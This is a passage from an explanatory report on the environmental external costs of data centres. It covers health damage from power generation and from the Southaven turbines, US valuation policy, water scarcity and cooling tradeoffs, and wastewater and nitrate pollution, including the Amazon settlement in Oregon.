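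The rest of the gap is in the damage per megawatt-hour, which is $36 in the high-growth scenario and $18 in Muller's main estimate. Han and colleagues find more deaths per TWh, about 2.2 compared with Muller's 1.8, and their cost per death is also higher, at $16.6 million compared with $10 million. Both differences arise partly because they use the EPA's COBRA model, which also includes the cost of asthma symptoms, heart attacks and other illness, and covers ozone as well as fine particles.

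Han and colleagues also include the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts, though these account for only 8% of the total. In 2023, Virginia's generators emitted about 7% of what their permits allow, mostly during testing and maintenance, and the researchers assume 10%. If a long blackout caused Virginia's generators to emit as much as their permits allow, the health cost from those generators alone would be $2.2 billion to $3.0 billion that year.

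Muller's air-pollution figure is probably the better guide to present damage, because he uses emissions that power plants reported for 2025, while COBRA's baseline uses projections that account for regulations only up to May 2018. But in a sensitivity test, Muller assumes that deaths rise more steeply with pollution and gets $43 per megawatt-hour, which is more than Han and colleagues' figure. Epidemiologists' disagreement about how deadly fine particles are is therefore large enough to explain the whole difference between Muller's main figure and theirs.

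The 580 TWh scenario may also be too high. It requires data centres' electricity use to grow by 35% a year from about 234 TWh in 2025, whereas Smith and colleagues estimate growth of 22% for 2025. At 22% a year, electricity use would reach about 425 TWh and, at $36 per megawatt-hour, health costs would be about $15 billion.

Even the high figure is a small part of the total health cost of burning fuel. Han and colleagues put that cost at $508 billion in 2023 for American power plants, factories and buildings, and attribute 1.3% of it to data centres. The data-centre cost averaged $47 per household that year, but was about seven times as much in the worst-affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply electricity to data centres across the state line.

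Carbon figures are a poor guide to where this harm falls. Across the company's 13 sites, those with lower carbon emissions tended, if anything, to have higher health costs. In a simulation, Han and colleagues moved computing to the sites and hours with the lowest health costs, letting each site use up to 1.5 times its normal electricity. Health costs fell by 26%, while carbon emissions fell by only 1%.

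### How US agencies value the damage now

American federal agencies had used a social cost of greenhouse gases since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group that maintained the official figures. On 5 May, Jeffrey Clark's White House memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law requires it, and predicted that such cases would be "few to none". The memo revoked the figure of $190 a tonne, according to Chemnick's *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025).

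Clark's reason is that the uncertainties are too great and that a dollar figure would mislead the public. His list of uncertainties includes the discount rate, on which economists do disagree, but it begins with whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists do not seriously doubt. The memo also tells agencies to consider only effects within the United States unless the law requires more. That would leave most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the count, even though people harmed abroad are as much outside the transaction as people harmed in the United States.

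On 12 January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, the EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Environmental Justice Tracker*, 2026). In its economic analysis of the rule, the agency gives dollar figures for the cost of pollution controls but describes the health effects of nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide in words (EPA, 2026). It took the same approach when it repealed the 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026).

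The EPA argues that its earlier figures gave "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) added that the agency still considers health effects and will resume valuing them once its models are good enough. The spread in Muller's estimates partly supports the objection to a single number, but giving a range would address it. When a rule's costs are in dollars and its benefits are only in words, it is easy to treat the benefits as zero, even though nobody involved believes that the number of deaths is zero.

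Economists outside government still estimate the damage in money. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell find that the health benefits lost through the EPA's September 2026 repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants are alone worth more than twice what the EPA expects the repeal to save. Some states may also depart from federal policy. Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reports that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to the social cost of carbon.

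### The turbines at Colossus 2

National models like Muller's assume that data centres take their power from the grid. But connecting a large data centre to it can take years, and some developers install their own gas turbines to start sooner. One of the largest sets of these turbines powers Colossus 2, a data centre in the Memphis area owned by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.6 kilometres from the Tennessee border. Mississippi's regulators let them run as mobile equipment, exempt from the permits and emission limits that apply to a permanent power plant. By July 2026, their combined capacity was about 1.8 gigawatts.

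Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, looked for the effect with two satellite instruments that measure nitrogen dioxide in the column of air between the ground and the upper atmosphere. For each observation, they took the amount within 5 kilometres of the turbines and subtracted the amount 10 to 20 kilometres away, so that a change across the whole city would cancel out. They then compared April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. The difference between the near and far amounts had grown by about 49% of the earlier average near the site, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 74%.

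To check whether this was unusual, they repeated the comparison with the second satellite at 656 urban locations across the country, allowing for how much each one normally varies from year to year. Southaven scored 4.63 on their measure of abnormality. No other location scored above 1.82 in 2026, and the highest score anywhere in the previous six years was 2.68.

There is strong evidence that the turbines caused the rise. It grew as more turbines arrived, extended downwind of them, and was greatest when the wind was too weak to disperse the gas. To cause it, two other gas plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did. Construction can't explain it either, because there was no rise when builders were on the site before the turbines arrived.

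About 116,000 people live in the area where the increase exceeded the study's threshold, which was roughly a fifth of the earlier average near the site. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76% are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line. The 116,000 is a count of people who breathe more polluted air, not of people who fall ill. A satellite measures the whole column of air, so a 49% rise in its readings does not mean a 49% rise at street level. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 kilometres away and had reported no data for 2026.

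Qiang and colleagues estimated deaths separately. They used each turbine's type and running hours to calculate that the turbines emit about 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. They then used an air-quality model to estimate that the fine particles formed from these gases cause about 4.4 early deaths a year. They valued these deaths at $49 million, using a newer EPA figure of $11.3 million per death in 2019 dollars. That figure is about $13.6 million in 2024 dollars, while Muller uses $10 million. With the higher value, his national figure for air pollution would rise from $4.6 billion to about $6.2 billion.

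Most of the 4.4 deaths occur outside the area the satellites identified, because the particles take hours to form and, in that time, travel a long way. Only half of them are within about 150 kilometres of the site. Tennessee has 35% of the deaths, Mississippi 18%, and other states 47%, so more than 80% occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines.

The number of deaths is uncertain by a factor of about two. Muller's model, AP4, gives 6.0 deaths a year, and a steeper mortality response from a more recent study gives about 8.5. All these figures leave out ozone, childhood asthma from nitrogen dioxide, and particles emitted directly in the exhaust.

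The turbines produced the most abnormal rise in the country, but Qiang and colleagues' main model finds that they do about as much health damage per megawatt-hour as extra power from the regional grid. For nitrogen oxides alone, the turbines' damage is about 3.6 times the grid's. The totals are similar because part of the grid's extra power comes from coal plants, which also emit sulphur dioxide and fine particles. The turbines differ from the grid mainly in concentrating pollution on one set of neighbourhoods.

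The study does not price carbon dioxide, which is probably the larger harm. Its figures imply that the turbines generate about 5 TWh a year, and turbines of this kind emit nearly 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. They therefore emit about 3 million tonnes a year, which does nearly $600 million of damage at $190 a tonne and about $150 million at $50. Even the lower figure is three times the estimated cost of the deaths.

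### When is a catalyst worth its cost?

Much of the health damage is avoidable. Selective catalytic reduction involves injecting ammonia into the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Fourteen of the 68 turbines delivered to Southaven have this equipment. The others generated 78% of the electricity from April to July 2026 and emitted 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting catalysts to all the turbines would prevent 88% of the deaths.

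Whether a catalyst is worth the money depends on how many years of benefits are counted, because most of the cost comes at the start while the benefits arrive each year. The table shows the health damage that a catalyst on a new turbine prevents for each dollar it costs, when Qiang and colleagues discount later costs and benefits at 7% a year.

| Period counted | Damage prevented per dollar, all states | Damage prevented per dollar, Mississippi only |
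|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.18 | about $0.03 |
| 2 years | $0.33 to $0.34 | about $0.06 |
| 30 years | $1.49 to $1.62 | $0.27 to $0.29 |

For the 29 turbines in this calculation, the study's figures imply that catalysts would cost around $100 million over one year and prevent about $18 million of damage. Over 30 years, they would cost $150 million to $160 million and prevent about $240 million. The benefits would exceed the costs after 9 to 10 years.

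Mississippi's authorisation covers stays of less than a year. The January 2026 federal turbine rule sets looser nitrogen oxide limits for temporary turbines, which can stay for up to 24 months according to an EPA (2026) fact sheet. Turbines keep running at other sites after they leave. The company that leases out the Southaven turbines writes off their cost over 25 years, and one of its contracts with another data centre could last 18 years. If each regulator considers only the months a turbine spends at one site, a catalyst looks like a waste of money, and the turbine may run for its whole working life without one that would have been worth its cost.

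A regulator who counted only deaths in Mississippi would reject the catalyst even over 30 years, because more than four-fifths of the benefit goes to people in other states. Most of the damage is external to that regulator, as it is to the turbines' owner.

The 30-year result assumes that the turbines will run as hard as they did at Southaven and do as much harm per tonne of pollution wherever they go next. The benefits would be smaller in a remote desert. Some ammonia also escapes from the catalyst and forms fine particles, which lowers the benefit to between $1.20 and $1.47 per dollar at the ammonia levels that Mississippi allows for a permanent plant on the same site. Discounting at 3% instead of 7% raises the 30-year result to between $2.11 and $2.37, and the steeper mortality response raises it to about $3.

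Adding a catalyst to a turbine already in use costs about 25% more than fitting one at the start, and takes 12 to 14 years to pay off. For the turbines now at Southaven, the benefits over their remaining time there would cover less than 8% of the cost. Running the cleanest turbines first and removing them last would be cheaper, since it needs no new equipment. The current schedule does the reverse, because permission for all the turbines with catalysts expires at the end of 2026, while most of those without them can stay until between March and July 2027.

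## When does a data centre's water use harm other users?

An analyst can price carbon dioxide by multiplying tonnes by a single figure, but no single figure works for litres of water, because the harm depends on the place and the season. Taking a litre from a full river in March may harm nobody, while taking it from the same river in a dry August may leave a farmer with less water for irrigation.

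The harm also depends on where the water comes from and where it would otherwise have gone. If a data centre cools its servers with treated wastewater that the sewage works would have piped into the sea, no other user loses water. If the wastewater would have gone into a river from which a farmer irrigates, the farmer loses the water that evaporates but not the water that the data centre returns to the river. If the company bought the farmer's right to that water at a price the farmer accepted, the sale compensates the farmer, but people who fish in the river may still have an uncompensated loss.

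*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) compares how withdrawals would affect American rivers in a drought. Taking 14 million litres a day would use 0.05% of the flow available for use in the Missouri, but 104% of that in Arizona's Salt River.

### Weighting litres by scarcity

Some researchers multiply each litre by a weight that is higher where water is scarcer. *GreenDirector* (2026), a paper on where to run computing jobs, describes AWARE ("available water remaining") as the consensus method. The European Commission uses AWARE in its standard for products' environmental footprints.

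Talukder, Rahim and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Bits and Drops*, apply an American version to data centres. For each county and month, they take the water available and subtract what people and ecosystems need. The weight is then:

weight = amount left over in the US reference case ÷ amount left over in that county and month

If the reference amount is 10 units, a county with 50 units left over has a weight of 0.2, and a county with 2 units left over has a weight of 5. The weights cannot go below 0.1 or above 100. A million litres that evaporate in the wettest counties therefore count as 100,000 litres, and a million in the driest count as 100 million.

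The weight measures how little water remains, not what other people would have done with the water or whether anyone paid them for it, so the second million does not necessarily do a thousand times as much damage in money. The weight can also be for the wrong place. If a desert city brings in water by canal, the loss may fall on a river basin hundreds of kilometres away.

Talukder and colleagues find that nearly 75% of 4,147 American data-centre locations have at least one month of water stress a year, and 12% are under stress all year. About 30% reach the maximum water-stress weight in at least one month. The threshold for the 75% is low, because the researchers treat any weight above 1 as above-average stress and one such month is enough. They also count a small, air-cooled site the same as a huge one with cooling towers.

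Weighting water use by local scarcity can still change decisions about where to run computing. Talukder and colleagues simulated moving computing between cities to use as few litres as possible. This sometimes raised the scarcity-weighted total, because the work moved to cities that needed less cooling water but where water was scarcer. Minimising weighted water use and carbon emissions together cut weighted water use by up to 25%, although the simulation assumed perfect knowledge of future conditions.

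### How much water do data centres use?

American data centres used about 17 billion gallons (64 billion litres) of water on site in 2023, and public water systems supply an estimated 97% of their on-site needs, according to Western Water's *Data Centers and Water* (2026).

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centres will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons (300 to 570 billion litres) of water in 2030 and consume 60 to 110 billion gallons of it. They would account for 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw, but 4% to 7% of the water consumed from those systems. Their share of consumption is larger because they consume about 75% of the water they take, mostly by evaporation, while the systems' other customers consume about 12% on average and return much of the rest to sewage works.

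The projection assumes that data centres keep using as much water per unit of computing as they did in 2024. If that amount falls by 10% a year, the totals could be half as large. Large reductions are possible, since on-site consumption ranges from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing among the 12 companies in Han and colleagues' data. Among the five largest operators in the data, one unnamed company consumes almost three-quarters of the water but uses only about a third of the computing energy.

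Data centres' indirect water use, at the power plants that supply them, is larger than their direct use but much less certain. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's Center for Water Policy estimates it at 211 billion gallons (about 800 billion litres) for 2023, or about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) estimates 226 billion litres a year for 472 very large sites, or only 1.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. These sites consume another 74 billion litres directly.

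Much of the disagreement is about hydropower. In their main estimate, Guidi and Dominici attribute 8 litres of reservoir evaporation to each kilowatt-hour of hydropower. When they attribute none, indirect use falls from 226 to 128 billion litres, or 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. Most of that evaporation would happen anyway, so the lower figure is the better guide to external costs, except where growing demand leads someone to build a dam or keep one in service.

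Power plants seldom use drinking water, so their consumption mostly affects people who depend on rivers and aquifers rather than a town's taps. Guidi and Dominici find that data centres' direct water use coincides with water stress mainly in the western and south-central states, while indirect use, at power plants, is heaviest in a few eastern grid regions that burn a lot of coal and gas. Three of the 24 regional grid operators in their data account for 59% of indirect use. But Guidi and Dominici assume that every site uses the same amount of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, so their map of direct use is based on the location of computing rather than on measured water use.

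### Andy Masley's case

The American writer Andy Masley makes the best-known argument that these volumes are too small to worry about. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, billed him as "the most influential debunker of data center myths" when it released the podcast episode *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026).

Masley calculates that data centres accounted for about 0.2% of the fresh water consumed in the United States in 2023, including water consumed at power plants, or 0.04% counting only water used on site. He attributes a fifth of data centres' water use to AI. Based on newer estimates of AI's share of data centres' electricity, a third to 40% would be closer, but AI would still account for less than 0.1% of the country's water consumption.

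He expects data centres to consume 150 million gallons a day on site in 2030, or 55 billion gallons a year, which is slightly below the bottom of Han and colleagues' range. Yet he puts this at 0.12% of consumption and they put theirs at 4% to 7%, because they divide by consumption from public water systems and he divides by all the fresh water the country consumes, most of which goes to crops. Their percentage is more relevant to a town's waterworks and his to a river that farms also use. Both are national averages, though, and as Han and colleagues point out, there is no "national reservoir".

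Masley also estimates that in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, data centres account for 0.12% of water use and golf courses for 3.8%, and that data centres bring in about 50 times more tax per gallon than golf courses. He argues that a desert city needs some industry to pay for its services, so it should prefer the industries that earn the most from each gallon. Anyone who objects to all industry there, he says, is objecting to the city itself.

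This is a good argument about how to divide a fixed supply. If a data centre replaces a golf course and uses no more water, the county gains revenue without drawing more from its rivers and aquifers. The argument is weaker where the data centre adds to total demand, which Masley accepts is a reasonable worry in dry regions.

Tax per gallon also does not measure external cost. Like the factory that was worth running despite the damage to the fishery, a data centre may benefit a county overall while a neighbour with a failing well gets none of the tax revenue. That revenue is not guaranteed either. Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026) reports that Arizona has just paused some of its data-centre tax incentives for three years, partly to reconsider which projects deserve them.

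*Follow Up on AI Use Environmental Concerns* (2025), from the newsletter Interrupted Thoughts, accepts Masley's quantities but disputes where the taxes go. It argues that in heavily indebted countries, revenue often goes to foreign creditors and a national elite, not to the people who share the water. It applies this argument to disputed projects in Uruguay and Chile, and concedes that Masley may be right about Maricopa County. It gives no figures on how either country spends such taxes, so it identifies a gap in Masley's argument but doesn't show that local people are worse off.

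### Dry places, clusters and missing data

Masley's percentages are good evidence that data centres are rarely the main cause of a water shortage, but they are weak evidence about the harm from one more litre. Where farms, golf courses and data centres all draw on the same shrinking supply, an extra litre does the same damage whoever takes it. A user that takes 0.1% of the total therefore imposes a small external cost overall, but as much per litre as a golf course does.

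Critics reply that data centres are being built in the wrong places. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress. Masley objects to a Bloomberg map of water stress because it marks Northern Virginia as highly stressed, and he could find no other source that does. But a region can be wet on average and still run short in a dry summer. Akinade and colleagues report that data centres account for 1% of withdrawals in the Washington area, which includes Northern Virginia, but 9% of yearly consumption and up to 12% in summer, when the Potomac is lowest.

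More than 290 data centres in the Potomac basin contribute to that total. Regulators usually assess projects separately, so each one can look harmless. Together, the data centres consume about 4 million gallons (15 million litres) a day on average, and the basin's planners expect this to reach about 22 million gallons a day by 2050.

A data centre that uses a large share of a city's water does not necessarily harm the local river. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* reports that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed roughly 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's total. The city is on the Columbia, one of the largest rivers in North America, and Akinade and colleagues estimate that a large data centre there would cause effectively no drought stress. The pressure is on the city's own supply, which it plans to increase by expanding a reservoir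 in a national forest. A later section on bills covers who pays for such expansions.

Poor data weakens both sides' claims. *Answering your questions about data centers and water* (Trygve M., 2026), a USAFacts article, finds that the federal government publishes little on the subject and that nobody has compiled the local records. Errors can therefore go uncorrected for a long time. In her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao compared the water use of a proposed Google data centre in Chile with that of local residents. Masley challenged the figure, and Hao (2025) published a correction, explaining that the government document she relied on had used the wrong units. Masley has also said that his own comparison with the steel industry is probably wrong, because his source confused withdrawal with consumption.

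### Phoenix

Phoenix is a good test of both cases because it is very dry and has many data centres. The Arizona Republic's *Data centers guzzle Arizona's water and power. We calculated how much* identified 71 campuses planned or operating in Maricopa County. Those already running have at least 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, and the planned ones would add at least 8.5.

Data centres in the Phoenix area use little water directly so far. Ceres, an environmental advocacy group, estimates that they use about 385 million gallons (1.5 billion litres) a year, which could rise to 3.8 billion gallons, according to Grist. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of the region's total use in 2024, whereas farms account for around 35%. State records show that industrial water use in the area has been level for several years. Sarah Porter, who studies water policy at Arizona State University, told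 Grist that the situation is not an emergency at the moment.

These figures can be reconciled with the finding that 14 million litres a day would exceed the Salt River's available flow in a drought, because Phoenix also has groundwater and a canal from the Colorado River. That amount is about 0.2% of what Maricopa County uses in a day. A measure based on one river's flow greatly exaggerates the immediate threat to a city with other supplies, but is a better guide to what could happen if those supplies failed. In the worst case, the federal government could cut almost all deliveries through the canal, which provide about a quarter of the water that central Arizona's cities and farms use. Every remaining litre would then be worth far more to other users, even if the data centres' water use had not changed.

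Local rules already make companies bear part of the cost. The Water Desk's *Data centers a small, but growing factor in Arizona's water budget* describes a limit in the suburb of Chandler of 115 gallons a day per 1,000 square feet of building, above which a company has to find its own supply. A 300,000-square-foot building could use about 130,000 litres a day. Slides from WRRC (2026), a University of Arizona water conference, put the use of a 50-megawatt data centre with evaporative cooling at 90,000 litres an hour, which would exhaust that allowance in less than an hour and a half. Mesa, Avondale and Phoenix have also capped industrial use and require companies to buy extra supplies to exceed the cap. If a company does this by paying another user to give up water, much of the cost is no longer external.

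Porter's main concern is that a city may commit water to a data centre and then have none left for a later user, such as a brewery. This is an external cost if the data centre pays only for pumping and treatment, but not if it pays what the water would be worth to the next bidder, because it then bears the cost of excluding the brewery.

The larger risk may be outside the city. Ceres estimates that power plants serving data centres could eventually use 14.5 billion gallons a year in Arizona, nearly four times its highest figure for direct use in the Phoenix area. Many power plants are in rural areas, where they may pump groundwater. Porter warns that these areas often have fewer protections.

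All these numbers are estimates, because the companies Grist contacted would not give figures for individual sites. Porter has also criticised the Ceres study, telling the Phoenix New Times that it compared data centres' water use with far too low a figure for Scottsdale, which delivers 32.5 billion gallons a year.

### Saving water by using more electricity

Google's first Arizona data centre, east of Phoenix, uses air cooling. Kevin Thompson, a state utility regulator, said at an Axios event that Google had originally proposed evaporative cooling. He acknowledged "a tradeoff" but said that Arizona is more concerned about water.

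Avoiding evaporative cooling saves water but uses more electricity, especially on the hottest days. Han and colleagues quote a technology company's statement that evaporative cooling at its new Louisiana sites cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% when the grid is at its summer peak. If that applies to the whole site, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts on a hot afternoon with evaporative cooling would draw 133 to 154 without it. Akinade and colleagues take the range to cover only the power used for cooling, which would make the difference much smaller. The extra electricity use is modest over a whole year. Of two sites that one company runs in Nevada, the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6% to 10% more electricity for the same computing.

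The extra electricity for dry cooling also takes water to generate, but usually less than the cooling towers would have evaporated. The table compares dry cooling with evaporative cooling that uses 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, the industry average in the WRRC slides. It assumes power plants consume 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the national average excluding hydropower cited by Talukder and colleagues, and that gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour supply the extra power. The table's small electricity penalty is close to the Nevada result, and its large one is about the highest at which Talukder and colleagues still find dry cooling attractive.

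| For each kilowatt-hour of computing | Small penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Extra electricity | 0.1 kWh | 0.3 kWh |
| Water saved at the data centre | 1.8 litres | 1.8 litres |
| Extra water at power plants | 0.18 litres | 0.54 litres |
| Net water saved | 1.62 litres | 1.26 litres |
| Climate damage per 1,000 litres saved, carbon at $190 a tonne | about $5 | about $18 |
| The same, carbon at $50 a tonne | about $1 | about $5 |

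Dry cooling therefore saves water in both cases. With the large penalty, it would make scarcity worse only if water were more than about 3.3 times as scarce at the power plants as at the data centre. Talukder and colleagues find this kind of reversal in some American markets, where the local grid relies on power plants in very dry places.

Dry cooling can save water and still increase total harm. With the large power penalty and carbon at $190 a tonne, it is worth its climate damage only if every 1,000 litres left in the basin are worth at least $18 to other people and wildlife. American businesses pay about $1.50 for that much treated water, according to government figures that Masley quotes. The comparison is rough, because a water bill may leave out the harm to other users and wildlife, but it suggests that dry cooling with a large power penalty probably does more damage than it prevents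 where water is plentiful. It may well be worthwhile in a desert if the penalty is small.

Servers that can run on warm liquid should reduce the penalty, but Han and colleagues note that air still removes about 20% or more of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks. Even by Masanet's calculation, a dry cooler also needs a chiller once the outside air is above 40 °C. When Axios visited Google's Arizona site in June, the temperature was nearly 42 °C. Thompson said residents' greatest worry was that electricity would become unreliable and more expensive when they most needed air conditioning.

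Some operators combine the two methods. Akinade and colleagues describe a two-year trial in which a hybrid system roughly halved a data centre's on-site water use without making it less energy-efficient. Microsoft told Grist that its water-cooled data centres in Arizona consume water only above 85 °F (29 °C). Combining the methods keeps yearly water use down and reduces demand on the grid in hot weather, but the data centre then takes its water on the days when households and farms need the most.

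## Do data centres pollute rivers and groundwater?

When a cooling tower evaporates 75 of every 100 litres it takes in, the remaining 25 litres, called blowdown, are four times as concentrated as the original water. If that water had 10 milligrams of nitrate per litre, which is the American drinking-water limit, the blowdown has 40, or four times the limit. The tower has not created any nitrate, because the total is still 1,000 milligrams.

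Cooling water may also contain chemicals that operators add to control microbes, corrosion and scale. Mike Kucinski of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) made this point to the Oregon Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee in March 2026, according to the summary of the committee's *Session 2* (2026).

An operator can lower the nitrate concentration in the blowdown by draining the tower more often, but this discharges more nitrate in total. If the concentration is only allowed to double, the tower has to take in 150 litres and drain 75 to evaporate the same 75 litres. Each litre drained then contains 20 milligrams of nitrate instead of 40, but the total rises from 1,000 milligrams to 1,500. A permit that limits only the concentration can therefore encourage a company to discharge more nitrate.

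### Permits and sewers

The federal Clean Water Act generally prohibits anyone from discharging a pollutant from a pipe or similar source into a river without a permit, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Navigating Oregon's New 1200-Z Industrial Stormwater Discharge General Permit* explains. Oregon also requires permits for wastewater that goes onto land. Kucinski (2026), in *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers*, lists four kinds:

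| Where the water goes | Volume per day | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Up to 25,000 gallons (95,000 litres) | General, with standard conditions |
| Land | More than that | Individual, for one site |
| River or other surface water | Up to 500,000 gallons (1.9 million litres) | General |
| River or other surface water | More than that | Individual |

Data centres in six Oregon cities, including Portland and The Dalles, discharge into the sewers instead. The city sets the conditions for discharge, and the sewage works dilutes the blowdown with everyone else's wastewater. In Hillsboro, a cluster of 18 data centres uses 1.76% of the city's water. If they evaporate three-quarters of it and the rest of the city's water all reaches the sewer, the salts in the city's sewage become about 1.3% more concentrated. Clean Water Services, the utility that treats this sewage, works under some of the strictest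 discharge limits in the country, according to its *Data Centers & Water Quality* (2026). Salt from data centres is therefore unlikely to do much harm in Hillsboro.

### Quincy's salty sewage

Quincy, in the dry east of Washington state, is much smaller but has several large data centres. Its city administrator, Pat Haley, told the Basin Business Journal (*Quincy system will reuse lots and lots of water*) that about three of every five gallons used for cooling evaporate. This makes the minerals in the remaining water 2.5 times as concentrated, and the EPA notes that the local groundwater is already rich in minerals.

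An ordinary sewage works breaks down organic waste but leaves most salts in the water. According to Haley, the state's Department of Ecology objected that the data centres' wastewater was raising mineral levels at the municipal plant above what Microsoft's permit allowed. Microsoft therefore paid for a separate plant to treat blowdown (Data Center Dynamics, *Microsoft funds Quincy data center wastewater treatment plant*). The plant cleans the water and returns it to the data centres for cooling, so none of it has to go into a river (KPQ, *Quincy*). Microsoft began building the system in 2007, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Quincy debuts industrial wastewater reuse systems*, and it opened in 2021.

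Haley describes minerals above a permitted level but doesn't mention damage to fish, crops or wells, so the plant may have prevented harm that had not yet happened. It also shifted the cost of prevention onto the company responsible. Someone still has to dispose of the salts the plant removes.

### Chemicals that few people test for

Much less is known about the additives. When a member of the Oregon committee asked whether anyone has to test or monitor the water that data centres discharge, Kucinski said he didn't know of any universal requirement. He also said that some data centres are reluctant to tell DEQ where their water comes from, how often they recirculate it and what they put in it. An outsider can't work out how concentrated the blowdown is without knowing the water's source and how often it is recirculated, and a laboratory doesn't know which additives to test for unless the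 data centre discloses them.

The use of additives differs from site to site. In 2025, Microsoft applied to discharge cooling water "with additives" from its Malaga campus in Washington and cooling water without additives from its East Wenatchee campus, according to separate notices from the Washington State Department of Ecology (2025).

Columbia Riverkeeper, an environmental group that works to protect the Columbia River, has a longer list of concerns. In *Data Centers Impacts on Water*, the group's slides for the same committee, Campbell (2026) writes that wastewater "can contain" biocides, heavy metals and PFAS, a family of very long-lasting synthetic chemicals, and that municipal sewage works don't normally aim to remove such pollutants. Campbell gives no measurements of these substances at any data centre, and raises the effect of discharged water on watersheds only as "questions".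 In a February report, Columbia Riverkeeper (2026) calls for a moratorium on new data centres. Campbell also asks the state to make data centres report what they discharge, which would help answer those questions whether or not one supports a moratorium.

### Nitrate in Morrow and Umatilla counties

The Lower Umatilla Basin in north-east Oregon has irrigated farms, food factories, at least 13 Amazon data centres and groundwater badly polluted with nitrate, which comes mainly from fertiliser and manure. Nitrate can stop a baby's blood from carrying enough oxygen, and long exposure may lead to cancer and thyroid disease in people of any age. Amazon opened its first data centre there in 2011, but 23% of groundwater samples already exceeded the federal nitrate limit of 10 milligrams per litre in the mid-1990s.

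That figure comes from *Pearson, et al. v. Amazon Data Services, Inc* (2026), a complaint that six residents filed in federal court. According to the complaint, 2,069 of the area's roughly 4,500 residential wells had been tested by October 2025, and 634 of those were above the limit. Michael Pearson's well had 46.8 milligrams per litre.

The complaint alleges that Amazon's cooling systems use the same water three or four times, which concentrates the nitrate already in it. It doesn't accuse Amazon of adding nitrate. It alleges that the company then releases some of the water into open canals, from which it ends up on fields, and sends the rest to the Port of Morrow, a public body that collects wastewater from factories and data centres and pipes it to farms. From 2019 to 2022, the wastewater from one data centre averaged 14.8 milligrams of nitrate per litre, and the average at another reached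 56.6.

Amazon presents the canals as a benefit in *Oregon community and AWS work together to benefit local agriculture*, which describes the same kind of water as "recycled" and says it helps farmers grow maize and wheat. The two accounts can both be true, because nitrate is a fertiliser when a growing crop takes it up but a pollutant when it sinks past the roots. OPB's *Lamb Weston latest to settle in NE Oregon groundwater pollution case* (2026) describes an Oregon Capital Chronicle investigation that found the Port had for years spread wastewater in winter on fields that could not fully absorb it. The Port pledged in October 2025 to stop, according to CleanTechnica (2025).

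The residents' lawyers filed the complaint and announced a settlement on the same day, 31 March 2026, as OPB's *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution* (2026) reports. Amazon will pay $20.5 million and denies any wrongdoing. *Amazon Will Pay $20.5 Million Over Claims Data Centers Polluted Eastern Oregon* (McNamara, 2026) reports that the court has given only preliminary approval, with a hearing due on 12 January 2027, and has not ruled on whether Amazon contaminated anything. The complaint's figures are therefore allegations not tested at trial. In a related case, the potato company Lamb Weston has settled for $25 million and a large farm, Madison Ranches, for $6.2 million. The Port and several other defendants are due to face a jury in May 2027.

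The wastewater measurements end in 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, so they mostly reflect ordinary cloud computing. The case is good evidence that data centres can harm groundwater, but little of the harm in this case can be due to the recent growth of AI.

### How much extra harm did Amazon do?

The two sides' figures for volume are hard to reconcile. The complaint alleges that Amazon's data centres discharge at least 250 million gallons (950 million litres) a year to the Port. Schilz (2026), in *AWS Water Use in Oregon*, Amazon's slides for the state committee, says the company took 136 million gallons from the Port in 2024 and 284 million in all of Oregon. A cooling system can't drain more water than it takes in, and one that evaporated three-quarters of 136 million gallons would drain only 34 million. The complaint's figure therefore looks high, although Amazon may have used more water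 in earlier years or may send the Port water it gets from other suppliers.

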